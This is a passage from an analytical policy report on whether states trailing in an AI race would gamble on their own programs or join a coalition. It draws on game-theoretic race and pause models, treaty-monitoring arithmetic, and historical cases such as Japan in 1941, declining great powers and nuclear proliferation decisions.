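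Safety research can also cause the state behind to gamble. In another illustration, enmity is 0.3 and the risk of deploying at the limit varies. When the risk is between about 17% and 20%, the state behind can be expected to hold back if both sides settle on the safest stable pattern of behavior. Below 17%, both states always deploy the most powerful version they can. A discovery that reduced the risk from 18% to 16% would therefore make each attempt slightly safer but lead to many more attempts. Only a much larger improvement could make the race safer overall.

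### When the leader pauses and the state behind races

Roussel and colleagues give the two states a single choice between pausing for maximum safety and racing. Four quantities determine what they do:

- The *capability gap* determines each state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.
- The *winner's advantage*, *W*, sets the failure payoff, which is again 1 − *W*.
- The *cost of uncontrolled AI*, *C*, is again the harm from losing control as a multiple of the prize.
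- *Technological uncertainty* determines how much capability matters. When it is high, even a large lead doesn't make victory likely.

In the model, the 15% risk of catastrophe applies only if the winner was racing. A state that pauses can still win, and one of the two states always builds superintelligence eventually. A "pause" is therefore closer to developing AI slowly and very carefully than to a ban.

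Four outcomes are possible. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, both race, because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, both pause if each expects the other to, and otherwise both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the state behind races.

A state behind can gain by racing when the leader pauses, even if racing risks catastrophe. One example is a winner-take-all race (*W* = 1) with low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), in which the loss from uncontrolled AI equals the prize. If the state behind would have a 5% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, racing against a leader that pauses raises its chance to 19%. After subtracting the expected loss from catastrophe, racing is worth 0.13 to the state behind and pausing is worth 0.05, so it races.

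The leader could respond by racing too, which would restore its 95% chance of winning. But it would then face a 15% risk of catastrophe whenever it won, so racing would be worth about 0.66 to it. Pausing leaves it with an 81% chance of a safe win and is worth 0.78, so a leader this far ahead does better to pause even though its rival is racing. Pausing also keeps the total risk of catastrophe at about 3%, compared with 15% if both raced.

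With these numbers, the state behind races unless the harm from losing control exceeds about 3.9 times the value of the prize. Above that, both states pause. Subversion requires a fairly large gap between the states, because if the state behind had a base chance of more than about 21%, the leader would not pause while its rival raced.

Three changes make the state behind more cautious. Reducing *W* from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost at which it pauses from 3.9 to 2.4, because losing is less bad. Doubling technological uncertainty lowers it to about 1.9, because cutting corners does less to improve the state's chances when capability matters less. And a government that becomes more worried about losing control may reach the point of pausing without any change in the race. Roussel and colleagues argue that this worry has grown since 2023, citing expert statements, opinion polls and new government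 safety institutes.

The 15% figure comes from surveys of AI researchers. Roussel and colleagues cite results from more than 2,700 researchers, 38% to 51% of whom gave at least a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes. Such surveys are weak evidence for how much danger a race adds compared with a pause, which is the quantity the model uses. The same figure determines how much speed a state gains by racing, since any safety it gives up becomes an equal gain in capability. If racing carried a 5% risk, the speed advantage would be much smaller, and the state in our example would race unless the harm from losing control were more than 6.5 times the value of the prize.

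Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern for a different reason. They model two firms, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Safety research advances steadily, and the danger depends on how far the leading firm's technology is ahead of it. If the danger is great enough, there is a stable outcome in which the leader slows down or stops while the follower races at full speed, at least when safety research isn't too far behind. Only the leader's technology creates danger, so the follower can use the time to catch up without gambling, and both may then proceed at a safe pace. A state that races from behind is therefore not necessarily desperate.

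### How long would an agreement hold?

Even if both states want to pause, the one behind might secretly continue. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a 36-month pause between a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. The follower initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader (diffusion). When the leader stops, this knowledge runs out as the gap closes, so a follower that kept going would need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

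That gives the leader 12 months to discover the cheating and respond. But both countries keep accumulating chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later moves faster. A follower that began cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that began after two years would catch up in 5.7 months, even though the visible gap hadn't changed.

Gan then calculates how much monitoring would deter cheating. In the main example, a country values mutual restraint at 2.5, a successful secret advance at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. If a country is caught cheating in time, the result is an open race, so a 32% chance of being caught is enough to deter cheating. Reaching 32% takes more monitoring as the response window shrinks, and neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing. Under Gan's cost assumptions, the monitoring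 needed exceeds that limit once the window falls below 6.9 months, which happens in month 18.9.

A follower that relies more on its own research shortens the agreement's life:

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Time to catch up at the start | Agreement holds until |
|---|---|---|
| 81% | 12.0 months | Month 18.9 |
| 61% | 9.1 months | Month 8.0 |
| 41% | 7.6 months | Month 2.5 |
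| 0% | 6.0 months | Never starts |

All four followers are six months behind, so the visible gap is a poor guide to how long an agreement would last. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement in the main example to month 31.8 and makes an agreement possible, at least at first, even with the follower that matches the leader's computing power.

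If the leader would win 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower has less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement lasts only until month 10.8. Gan treats governments as risk-neutral and does not model a desperate one, but its formula can be used to illustrate how desperation could matter. If the follower valued mutual restraint at 2.0 instead of 2.5 because it feared being second permanently, deterring it would take a 55% chance of detection. It would also be willing to pay less for monitoring, so no agreement could start at the assumed cost.

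However, a follower that cheats might still lose the race. In Gan's main scenario, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader but then has nobody to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's pace. The leader still reaches the final milestone first, even if it waits the full 36 months before restarting. Cheating secretly is only worthwhile if a temporary lead has some use, such as coercing the other side.

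A high risk of catastrophe can also make the leader's threat to restart unconvincing. Gan's example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe in an open race, but the scenario behind it implies 80%. At 80%, the leader would rather stay paused than race in response to a secret advance, so monitoring can't deter the follower. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research. Until then, the follower can exploit the leader's caution, much as in Subversion.

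### Where the predictions differ

The table compares the models, using *W* = 0.7 for moderate hostility and *W* = 1 for high hostility in Roussel and colleagues' formulas. If both sides make the same choice, a distant state has a 5% chance of winning and a close one has a 40% chance. Distance means weak technology in Stafford and colleagues' model and dependence on diffusion in Gan's, where hostility doesn't vary.

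| State behind | Stafford and colleagues | Roussel and colleagues | Gan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, moderately hostile | Waits | Races if *C* is below 2.4 | Pause can last about 19 months |
| Distant, very hostile | Waits | Races if *C* is below 3.9 | Same |
| Close, moderately hostile | Waits until it catches up | Races if *C* is below 1.2 | Pause lasts 8 months or less |
| Close, very hostile | Cuts corners | Races if *C* is below 2.1 | Same |

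In these models, more hostility either makes the state behind more dangerous or has no effect. The models differ on how being further behind affects a state's behavior. Stafford and colleagues expect a state with little chance of winning to hold back, while in Roussel and colleagues' model, it takes a larger potential catastrophe to stop a state that is far behind than one that is close.

The reason is that the models differ in who can cause a disaster. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a state that fails to win can still cause a catastrophe, so a weak state takes almost the same risk as a strong one for a much smaller chance of victory. In Roussel and colleagues' model, only the winner can lose control. A state far behind therefore takes little risk, because it is unlikely to win, and racing can multiply its chance of winning by more than four. In the laboratory race run by Fernández Domingos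 and Han, too, only the winner risked a disaster.

The second assumption seems more realistic for a national AGI program, because a country can't lose control of a superintelligence it never builds. The first fits the hasty use of military AI, since even a mediocre system could start a war by misreading a radar signal. Rendall and colleagues note that automating decisions about nuclear weapons might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. A state far behind could therefore be dangerous because of how it uses military AI, even if its AGI program is too weak to endanger anyone.

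Neither model includes what states spend on racing, though, and this matters most for a state far behind. Suppose racing uses resources worth 0.02 of the prize, as the solo program did in our first example. In Roussel and colleagues' model, with *W* and *C* both equal to 1, a state with a 1% base chance gains about 0.02 by racing, which only offsets what it spends. States further behind would do better to stay out. Stafford and colleagues also expect that most states would invest in other technologies or sources of strength before spending unsustainably to stay in a research race.

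When costs are included, the models suggest that the states most likely to gamble are those close behind the leader and hostile to it. A state far behind would gamble only if it believed that losing meant ruin and had a cheap way to take the risk.

### Two players, one prize and no coalition

All three models in the table begin with a contest for one prize, and its size matters a great deal. In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, if *W* falls below about a fifth, a state that is far behind pauses even when losing control would be no worse than getting nothing. Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence, in Kreps and colleagues, implies that *W* is fairly small for a nuclear-armed state, at least where survival is concerned, but not for a country that relies on an ally's weapons.

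In these models, a state behind also has a real chance of finishing first. In Stafford and colleagues' version, the leader's position doesn't reduce the chance that a rival's attempt will succeed. Stafford and colleagues suggest that if a large enough lead were decisive, corner-cutting would be greatest just before the state behind had to give up. Gambling would then be a temporary danger, concentrated in the months or years when a state that had been close behind was falling far behind.

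The number of players seems to matter less for the basic result. Stafford and colleagues find the same pattern with three or more states, although two leaders and one state behind can sometimes be safer than either a three-way tie or a single leader. Armstrong and colleagues find that extra teams usually increase the danger. But even with more players, a model in which every state must race or wait describes middle powers poorly, because states like Japan or Germany can also sell equipment to the leaders, host their data centers or side with one of them.

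Stafford and colleagues get the same main results even when a disaster harms only the state that deploys the technology, as might happen if a new weapon killed its own operators. When a disaster would harm both states, a state with a reckless rival has an extra reason to hurry, because winning quickly would stop the rival from causing one.

The largest omission from these models, for our question, is a coalition that offers the state behind a guaranteed share. Without one, a state that doesn't win has to accept whatever losing brings. In the single-attempt example with an enmity of 0.7, the state behind gambled because an attempt reduced its expected loss from 0.70 to 0.67. A coalition share worth just over 4% of the difference between losing and winning would have reduced its expected loss by the same amount, and would have removed an 11% risk of disaster for everyone.

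In the Subversion example, the same state would want much more, because racing was worth 0.13 of the prize to it. It would turn down the 2% or less that Forethought's draft treaty would give a favored ally. Its base chance of winning was only 5%, but the leader's caution made racing more attractive. A coalition that develops AI slowly and safely may therefore have to offer larger shares than one that races, or stop outsiders from exploiting its caution. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study one such bargain, in which the leader shares some discoveries and the state behind gives up a dangerous line of research.

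## What have declining and outmatched states done?

Great powers have often seen a rival gain on them while they still had time to respond. Some started wars, including Japan, which attacked the United States in 1941 even though its own admirals doubted they could win. Many more limited their military spending, looked for allies and avoided conflicts.

### Fighting before the balance shifts

A state fights a preventive war when it expects to weaken and would rather fight now than face a stronger rival later. Fearon thinks a shift in power can't explain such a war by itself. The rising state doesn't want to fight while it is still weak, so it should offer concessions that leave the declining state better off than war would. A commitment problem prevents the deal, because the rising state could go back on it later. Lake and Wan (2025), in *Paradigm Shift*, credit both Fearon and Robert Powell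 with developing this theory. They add that the same problem arises when states bargain over something that affects the balance of power.

Suppose two states dispute a territory that yields 100 a decade for the next three decades. A war gives the winner all future income from the territory and costs each side 10. The declining state has a 70% chance of winning now, but a 20% chance in ten years. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 300 − 10 = 200 to it, and 80 to its rival. Both would do better with a permanent 70–30 split, which is worth 210 and 90. But after ten years the rival would rather fight than leave the declining state more than 50 of the remaining 200. Even if the rival gave up all the income from the first decade, the declining state could expect at most 150 from peace, so it attacks.

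This attacker is not gambling for resurrection, because it is still ahead, will probably win and has chosen the option with the higher average payoff. Iraq was in a somewhat similar position in 1980. Iran was much larger, but its revolutionary government had purged the officer corps and alienated its main ally, the United States, so Iraq had an advantage that was unlikely to last. Weisiger (2013) writes in *Logics of War* that almost everyone who has studied the war agrees that Saddam Hussein attacked for preventive reasons and overestimated how easily he would win. The war lasted eight years and restored the prewar status quo.

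The calculation changes if the declining state is already the weaker side. Suppose its chance of winning is 30% now and will be 10% in ten years. Fighting now is worth 80 to it and fighting later is worth 10, so the rival can avoid war by leaving it slightly more than 70 in the first decade. Both sides would prefer this to war. In this example, fear of broken promises is therefore not enough to explain why the weaker state would attack when it will probably lose. Either the rival is offering too little, or the weaker state overrates its chances, or it regards anything short of victory as ruin.

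One way to tell the motives apart is to ask whether a promise the rival could not break would keep the peace. It would avert a preventive war, but it wouldn't stop a state that found the promised terms themselves unbearable.

The political scientist Dale Copeland takes the preventive argument furthest. According to MacDonald and Parent's *Twilight of the Titans*, he argues that a state in deep decline that will almost certainly be attacked later can maximize its chance of survival only by fighting first. Concessions would leave it weaker when the war came. Copeland's argument is mainly about dominant military powers that fear losing their position, so it applies more naturally to an AI leader that sees a challenger catching up than to a state that is already behind.

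### Japan in 1941

Japan is the strongest case of an outmatched state that gambled. By the summer of 1941 it had been fighting in China for four years and held large parts of the country, but it could not finish the war. In July its troops occupied southern French Indochina, from which they could reach Malaya and the oil fields of the Dutch East Indies. The United States responded with an embargo that, according to *Japan's Decision for War in 1941* (Record, 2009), cut off 80% of the oil Japan needed. Japan's military leaders estimated that their oil reserves would last two years at most. Every month of negotiation used up fuel that the navy would need if the talks failed.

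The United States would restore trade only if Japan withdrew from both Indochina and China. The American proposal of November 1941 did not make clear whether "China" included Manchuria, which Japan had controlled for almost a decade. Even if it had given up Manchuria, Japan would have kept its home islands, Korea and Taiwan, and could have bought oil again.

The alternative was war with the United States, which had nearly twice Japan's population and more than five times its economic output, by Weisiger's figures. Japan's admirals warned the government that Japan might lose. Just after the embargo began, Admiral Nagano, the chief of the naval staff, said "it was doubtful whether or not we would even win". Admiral Yamamoto, who commanded the fleet, told the prime minister that Japan would do well for six months to a year but that he had no confidence in a war of two or three years. Yamamoto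 planned the attack on Pearl Harbor, but about two months before it he warned against starting a war "with so little chance of success".

Japan planned to seize the European colonies and the Philippines, build a defensive ring of islands, and inflict such heavy losses at each one that the Americans would eventually negotiate. Nobody in Tokyo expected to conquer the United States, but Record describes a belief among Japanese leaders that Americans were soft and divided. The plan also depended on Germany defeating the Soviet Union and then forcing Britain to surrender, which would leave the Americans with little to fight for. The Soviet army began its counterattack outside Moscow just before the attack on Pearl Harbor, so if Japan had waited a few weeks, its leaders might have seen that this part of the plan was failing.

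Japan's opening offensive went well, but the United States refused to negotiate and demanded unconditional surrender. By the time Japan surrendered in August 1945, about three million Japanese had died and American bombers had burned most of Japan's large cities. Japan then lost its whole empire, including the parts it could have kept in 1941.

### Desperation, misjudgment or mistrust?

Weisiger treats the attack as a preventive war. A paper for a leadership conference on September 6 predicted that if Japan made concessions, the United States would rearm, demand more and finally leave Japan "prostrate". At a meeting on October 30, the argument that it was better to fight now than later overcame the remaining doubts. Weisiger also points to Japan's large war aims, which included ending all American, British and Dutch influence in East Asia. Japan's leaders were pessimistic but still wanted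 a victory large enough to protect them from future American power, whereas optimists might have expected to win a modest prize easily.

Withdrawal from China also fits Lake and Wan's point about bargaining over power itself. Japan would have had to give up territory first, then trust the United States to keep selling it oil. No American president could have guaranteed that a later one wouldn't reimpose the embargo.

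But mistrust doesn't explain everything Japan's leaders said. On October 30 nearly all of them agreed that accepting the American terms would eventually make Japan a third-rate power, economically dependent on the United States. That objection would apply even if the Americans kept every promise. Record emphasizes this motive, arguing that Japan faced either economic suffocation or the surrender of its empire, and that pride ruled out surrender. On this reading, Japan's leaders were gambling for resurrection. They thought a settlement would take away almost everything they cared about, so they took a small chance of keeping it.

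Japan's leaders wanted to keep their country's rank, since the American terms did not threaten its existence. Japan could still have fed and defended itself without China, so its leaders had themselves set the threshold below which an outcome seemed worthless. They also had more personal reasons to fear a retreat. Japanese officers had murdered a prime minister in 1932 and several senior officials in 1936, and they might have killed a leader who gave up China.

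The case for misjudgment is also strong, although the mistake was mostly political. Japan's leaders understood American industry fairly well but misread American voters. Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Record quotes, called it "most unreal" to assume that the United States would accept such losses after a short struggle. If Japan's leaders privately saw a one-in-three chance that the Americans would negotiate, the war looked like a much better bet than it was. Nobody seems to have written such a figure down, but leaders who saw no acceptable alternative had a strong motive to believe in American weakness, much as Germany's admirals had in 1917.

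The Americans also made mistakes. Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, thought that no rational Japanese could expect anything but disaster from an attack. The attack did lead to disaster for Japan, but the embargo Acheson supported had made war more likely. Some writers claim that President Roosevelt deliberately goaded Japan into attacking. Robert Butow, writing in Prologue Magazine, rejects this claim as unsupported by the archives.

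All three explanations probably contain some truth. An outmatched government was running out of time, found the available settlement intolerable, did not trust the other side to honor it, and convinced itself that it had a way to win. A small change in any of these conditions might have prevented the attack. For example, a partial agreement that restored some oil in return for leaving Indochina would have given the government more time, even without settling anything about China.

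### What most declining powers did

Robert Gilpin, another theorist of preventive war, wrote that leaders who had to choose between declining and fighting "most generally fought". In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), MacDonald and Parent tested this claim against the record of the great powers since 1870. They studied retrenchment, which means cutting back foreign commitments to match shrinking resources.

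MacDonald and Parent chose their cases by a rule, so that famous wars would not dominate the sample. They counted a great power as declining if it fell in the ranking of great powers by economic output and stayed down for at least five years. Eighteen cases met the rule. Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, their summary for policymakers, reports that 11 to 15 of the 18 retrenched, depending on how strictly one defines the term. War broke out around the time of the change in rank in one to four cases (6–22%).

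The declining powers also behaved more cautiously than other great powers on most measures. Over five years, their armed forces shrank by 0.8% on average, while those of the others grew by 2.1%. Their military spending rose by 2.2%, compared with 8.4% for the others. They were 26% less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. Powers in steep decline signed an average of 3.6 new alliance agreements in five years, about twice as many as the average great power. Democracies and autocracies were about equally likely to retrench.

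Six of the 15 powers that retrenched (40%) later regained their former rank, while none of the three that didn't retrench did. This is only weak evidence that retrenchment caused the recoveries, because if those three had each had the same 40% chance of recovering, all three would still have failed about 22% of the time.

MacDonald and Parent expanded the study into *Twilight of the Titans* in 2018, with a revised list of 16 cases. Two of the declining powers kept their existing policies, one expanded and 13 retrenched, according to their tally as quoted in The Federalist's *The Case For Continuing Foreign Policy Retrenchment After Trump* (2019).

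The book explains that a small decline isn't threatening enough to justify a war, and a deep one usually comes from economic and social weaknesses that a war wouldn't fix. The rival may also run into trouble, which gives the declining state a reason to wait. Even if a state wins, it may not preserve its lead. Sparta, the original example of a power that fought because it feared a rising rival, defeated Athens but soon lost its leading position to Thebes.

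*衰落大国战略收缩的机理* (Ma 2020), a Chinese-language review of the book, lists four conditions that make retrenchment easier: the declining state is not ranked first, has capable allies, can leave one region without weakening its position in others, and has little fear of invasion. Japan in 1941 met the first condition but had trouble meeting the others. Its main ally was on the other side of the world, and General Tojo, who became prime minister that October, argued that leaving China would endanger Manchuria and Korea too. Most states behind in AI look better placed to retrench than Japan was, particularly those with a powerful ally nearby or nuclear weapons of their own.

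### Were these powers desperate?

The most serious objection to the study is that few of these powers were in real danger. Robert Ross writes in *Beyond Theoretical Determinism* (2020) that only Britain, in 1908, faced an immediate threat to its survival when it decided to retrench. He also argues that Britain was in fact competing with Germany instead of retrenching. It launched its first Dreadnought, a new and much more powerful kind of battleship, in 1906, and its naval budget rose every year until the First World War.

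If he is right, the study mostly shows that states don't gamble when they can withstand losing some ground. The threshold argument predicts this too, since it says that only states that would otherwise lose something essential act recklessly. The deepest declines come closest to testing the argument. The book defines a decline as deep when a state's share of the great powers' combined output falls by more than four percentage points within five years. Two of its detailed cases qualify, Russia from 1903 and France from 1925. According to Ma, both retrenched less than the theory predicts, and both later suffered major failures.

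Economic rankings also miss some of the fears that matter most. Zelikow (2019), in *Decline or Renewal?*, notes that the rule leaves out Germany in 1914, although its chancellor was privately gloomy that July about Russia's growing military power. Zelikow doesn't think the chancellor was planning a preventive war, but he thinks German fears affected how the crisis developed. The rankings would also miss an oil embargo or a losing war like Germany's in 1917.

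Zelikow would have preferred a list of the times when a country's leaders seriously debated whether they were in decline. He thinks such a list might be three times as long and would still support MacDonald and Parent, but would show more varied behavior. Under Mao Zedong, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward. Still under Mao, it made peace with the United States after the Cultural Revolution had badly weakened it again.

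The cases aren't fully independent either. Ma names three British ones among the 16 (1872, 1908 and 1946), so the total partly reflects how Britain, a rich island with a strong navy, tended to behave. The list also mixes leading powers with middle-ranking ones, as Defense One (2018) notes, and losing first place might feel different from falling from a middle rank. That difference would be reassuring about states behind in AI, since most of them have never led.

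### The Soviet retreat

The Soviet Union had far more to lose in the late 1980s than most powers in the study. Its economy was stagnating, it was spending heavily on its armed forces, and it was falling behind in computing and electronics. It also had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals in the world and hundreds of thousands of soldiers in Eastern Europe.

MacDonald and Parent's data include the Soviet Union from 1987, which Ma describes as one of two unusually belligerent cases, along with Britain from 1946. Neither fought a preventive war. In December 1987 Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to eliminate a class of nuclear missiles. A year later he announced that he would cut the Soviet armed forces by half a million troops. He withdrew from Afghanistan, let the communist governments of Eastern Europe fall in 1989 and accepted a united Germany inside NATO.

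Gorbachev could retreat partly because nobody was likely to invade a country with so many nuclear weapons. The Texas National Security Review's *Rising Power Strategies toward Declining States* discusses Joshua Shifrinson's work, which suggests that rising states are more careful with a declining rival that can still defend itself. American officials also saw a danger in pushing too hard. George Shultz, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, wanted to keep the Soviet Union well behind but "not so far behind that they become desperate and dangerous". The Federalist quotes this remark from Shifrinson's book.

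The retreat didn't save the Soviet state, which broke up in December 1991. If Soviet leaders had known this in 1987, some might have preferred a gamble. Gorbachev's government had settled, but a few senior officials did gamble in August 1991, once they saw that the union was close to breaking up. They detained Gorbachev and tried to seize power to hold the union together. The coup collapsed within three days and hastened the breakup.

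### Countries that stop rising

The political scientist Michael Beckley argues that countries are most dangerous when a long period of rapid growth ends. He sets this out in *The Peril of Peaking Powers* (2023) and, with Hal Brands, in *Danger Zone* (2022). A boom raises a country's ambitions, pays for powerful armed forces and alarms the neighbors. When growth stalls, the government keeps its forces and ambitions but expects its position to worsen. It may crack down at home and look abroad for markets, resources and territory.

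Beckley's cases include the United States, which expanded its navy and took overseas colonies after the slump of the 1890s, and Russia, whose push into Manchuria and Korea led to war with Japan in 1904. Germany before 1914 and Japan in the 1930s are the most violent examples. Brands and Beckley think China may be entering a similar period.

MacDonald and Parent's findings don't directly contradict this, because a country's growth can slow without the country falling in the rankings. Beckley's thesis also applies specifically to states with new strength and disappointed expectations. In AI, this would be a country that had nearly caught up and then stalled, with its data centers already built and its best chance of catching up fading. A country that had never been close would not have the same means or sense of loss.

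Several cases fit the thesis poorly. Germany's economy was still growing well before 1914, and its leaders worried more about Russian railways and soldiers than about German growth. The American Interest (2018) describes Russia making progressively stronger moves as it recovered from its weakness of the 1990s. Zelikow finds a similar pattern after Japan defeated Russia in 1905. Russia retrenched and rebuilt its economy, and its leaders then became more aggressive because the recovery had worked.

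Japan is a difficult case for Beckley's argument because its growth collapsed in the 1990s after decades of rapid expansion, yet it did not become aggressive. Beckley could plausibly reply that Japan had American protection and open markets for its exports, but that would mean a slowdown is dangerous only for countries without them. Taylor Fravel's research on China's borders is also evidence against Beckley's conclusion. Fravel found that when the Chinese government faced serious unrest at home, it usually offered its neighbors compromises in territorial disputes, because it needed their help or wanted quiet borders.

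### Remembered gambles and forgotten settlements

The Belfer Center's *Thucydides's Trap Case File* gives a much bleaker picture than MacDonald and Parent. It summarizes political scientist Graham Allison's account of 16 rivalries from the past 500 years in which a rising power challenged a ruling one. Twelve of the 16 (75%) led to war. Lynch and Hoffman (2020) survey several such studies and also find that the vast majority of great power transitions since 1500 involved war.

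The studies count different things. Allison chose important rivalries, some of which lasted for decades, and a rivalry often seems important because it led to war. MacDonald and Parent started from economic data, so they included many episodes that few people remember as crises, and they looked for wars close to the date when the ranking changed.

Even a mild preference for dramatic cases can distort the result. Suppose 100 declining states face a hard choice, and 10 gamble while 90 settle. Historians write well-known books about nine of the gambles and nine of the settlements. A reader of all 18 books would conclude that declining states gamble half the time, when the true figure is 10%. Lake and Wan describe a similar mistake in the study of war. Researchers used to look mainly at wars that had happened, and they saw how rare war is only when they counted every pair of states that could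 have fought.

Some of the missing cases are decisions not to act. Zelikow mentions that the United States considered preventive war between 1949 and 1954, while the Soviet Union was building its first nuclear weapons. The United States did not attack, so the episode is much less famous than Pearl Harbor.

When a gamble succeeds, people may also forget that it was one. Japan attacked a much larger Russia in 1904 and won, and people now remember a bold victory. If the United States had agreed to negotiate in 1942, historians might describe Pearl Harbor the same way. Lists of desperate gambles contain mostly failures partly because failure makes a decision look desperate, so they are a poor guide to how often long shots succeed.

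The best available estimate is that war follows an ordinary power's decline between 6% and 22% of the time. With only 18 cases, this estimate can't be very precise. If four of them led to war, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 6% to 48%, and that range assumes the cases are independent. The rate of gambling for resurrection should be lower, because not all of these wars were gambles by the declining side. In the book's version, only one power in 16 expanded.

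There is no usable estimate of how often states that expect to lose their independence gamble, because nobody has compiled a list of such states that includes the ones that gave in quietly. They presumably gamble more often than states in ordinary decline, but we can't use Japan in 1941 to estimate how much more often, since we know about that case because Japan gambled.

### Is war a fair guide to research programs?

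A failed war can bring invasion, occupation and the death of the leaders who started it. A failed AI program mostly wastes money, unless rivals attack it or it causes a catastrophe. Governments are therefore likely to be more willing to fund research that will probably fail than to start wars they expect to lose. States behind in AI would probably try solo programs more often than declining powers have gone to war, although many of those programs would be ordinary investments by states that were not desperate.

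Retrenchment is also hard to translate into AI policy. Declining powers often cut their armies to invest in the economy, and a national AI program could be such an investment. A government that disbanded two divisions to pay for data centers would count as cautious by MacDonald and Parent's measures, even if it had turned down a coalition. The figure for new alliances is more relevant. Powers in steep decline signed twice as many agreements as usual, which suggests that states losing ground become more interested in partners. But military allies usually keep their own armies, while members of Forethought's proposed coalition would have to stop training frontier models.

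Wars and research programs also differ in their timing and in how easily they can be stopped. Japan had to attack while it still had oil, and it could not call off the war when the plan went wrong. A government can start a small AI program, watch its rivals, and expand or cancel the program every year. This makes the first step less desperate, and it makes the choice harder to observe because the government spreads it over years instead of committing itself on a single day, as Japan did at Pearl Harbor.

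The resemblance would be closer if a leader cut off a trailing state's supply of advanced chips. The state's existing chips would lose value each year as better ones appeared elsewhere, so it would have a reason to act before they became useless. If the leader then demanded that the state give up its whole program in return for renewed access, it would be asking, as the United States did in 1941, for a concession that made every later promise harder to enforce. Even so, the trailing state could respond without attacking anyone, by smuggling chips, making its own or designing models that need fewer of them.

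Nuclear weapons programs resemble AGI programs more than wars do. A government can pursue one for years, often in secret, and abandon it without a military defeat. Many governments that considered nuclear weapons had an ally offering to protect them if they stopped.

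## Have states preferred their own nuclear program to an ally's protection?

The closest precedent for a state's choice between its own AGI program and a share in a coalition is the choice between building nuclear weapons and relying on an ally's protection. Building the weapons took years of expensive work that might fail, while protection cost less but left the state dependent on its ally.

Most governments never tried to build a bomb. *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek 2017) lists 31 countries known to have at least explored a nuclear weapons program. Nearly half of them dropped the idea before launching a program. The other 16 or 17 (two summaries of the paper differ) launched one, and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. About 160 other countries have no known record of exploring a program, though many of them had no enemy that would justify a bomb or no means of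 making one.

### Britain and France build their own

During the Second World War, a British government committee concluded that Britain could and should build a uranium bomb, and British scientists later joined the American Manhattan Project. Britain hoped this partnership would continue, but in 1946 Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned sharing atomic weapons information with any other country, under penalty of life imprisonment or death. Foreign users of American AI models had a milder version of this experience in 2026, when they temporarily lost access.

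Britain decided to build its own bomb in 1947, before NATO existed, so it did not have to give up a share in the American program or a formal American promise of defense. Its chances of success were good because the Americans had already proved that a bomb would work and some of the British team had helped them build it. Britain tested its first weapon in 1952.

Lanoszka (2018), in *Atomic Assurance*, gives two main reasons for the decision. Britain had faced Germany alone in 1940 and wanted to deter any similar attack. Its leaders also cared about Britain's rank, and the program's chief scientist wrote that the test of a first-class power was "whether it has made an atomic bomb". Such a government might have measured itself against the great power Britain used to be, as prospect theory would suggest. But the odds were good enough that even a government with no taste for risk could have gone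 ahead.

In 1958 Congress changed the law to let the United States share weapon designs with allies that had already made substantial progress on their own. Only Britain qualified at the time. Having its own bomb helped Britain, because assisting it would not create a new nuclear power. Lanoszka explains that there were other reasons for the change as well. President Eisenhower was open to sharing atomic technology, both governments wanted to repair relations after the Suez crisis of 1956, and the Soviet launch of Sputnik in 1957 had alarmed the whole alliance.

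Britain gave up some of its independence for this cooperation. It received 60 American Thor missiles, but the United States kept control of their warheads. It then relied on a new American missile, Skybolt, which the Kennedy administration canceled after failed tests. Britain had to negotiate for Polaris submarine missiles instead, and it still uses American missiles, now Trident.

France, unlike Britain, had an American guarantee through NATO when it began serious work on a bomb at the end of 1954. French leaders doubted that the United States would honor it. The United States had not used nuclear weapons to help France in Indochina, despite its talk of massive retaliation, and in 1956 it forced France and Britain to back down over Suez. In 1959 President de Gaulle asked Eisenhower whether future presidents would "take the risk of devastating American cities" to keep Paris free.

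France also agreed in 1957 to develop nuclear weapons jointly with Italy and West Germany. De Gaulle canceled the project when he returned to power in 1958, because he thought France should arm only itself and he distrusted West Germany's intentions. France tested its own bomb in 1960 and kept full control of its arsenal. Three countries had already built nuclear weapons by then, so its program was hardly a desperate gamble either.

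### South Korea and Sweden stop

South Korea had a defense treaty with the United States, more than 50,000 American troops on its soil in the 1960s, and American nuclear weapons. In 1970 President Nixon announced that he would withdraw one of the two American divisions, reducing the number of troops from 61,000 to 40,000. South Korea's president, Park Chung-hee, had thought that sending soldiers to Vietnam would prevent this. In August, Vice President Agnew told reporters in Seoul that all American troops would leave within five years.

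That month Park's government set up two agencies to look into nuclear weapons, and a program began in earnest in 1972. It was unlikely to succeed without foreign help. South Korea hired a French company to design a plant to extract plutonium from spent fuel and sought a suitable reactor from Canada, but Lanoszka describes the program as still "largely aspirational" in 1974.

American officials discovered it late that year. They threatened to block financing for South Korea's next nuclear power plant and persuaded France to withdraw its help. According to a British diplomatic note, the American ambassador said he had orders to threaten an end to all economic aid and the removal of American nuclear weapons. President Ford also reassured Park that the remaining troops would stay. South Korea canceled the program and ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which states without nuclear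 weapons promise not to acquire them.

The settlement was fragile. President Carter took office in 1977 planning to withdraw all American ground troops, and South Korean officials began hinting again that they might need a bomb. Carter eventually dropped the plan, but South Korean scientists broke nuclear safeguards rules into the early 1980s.

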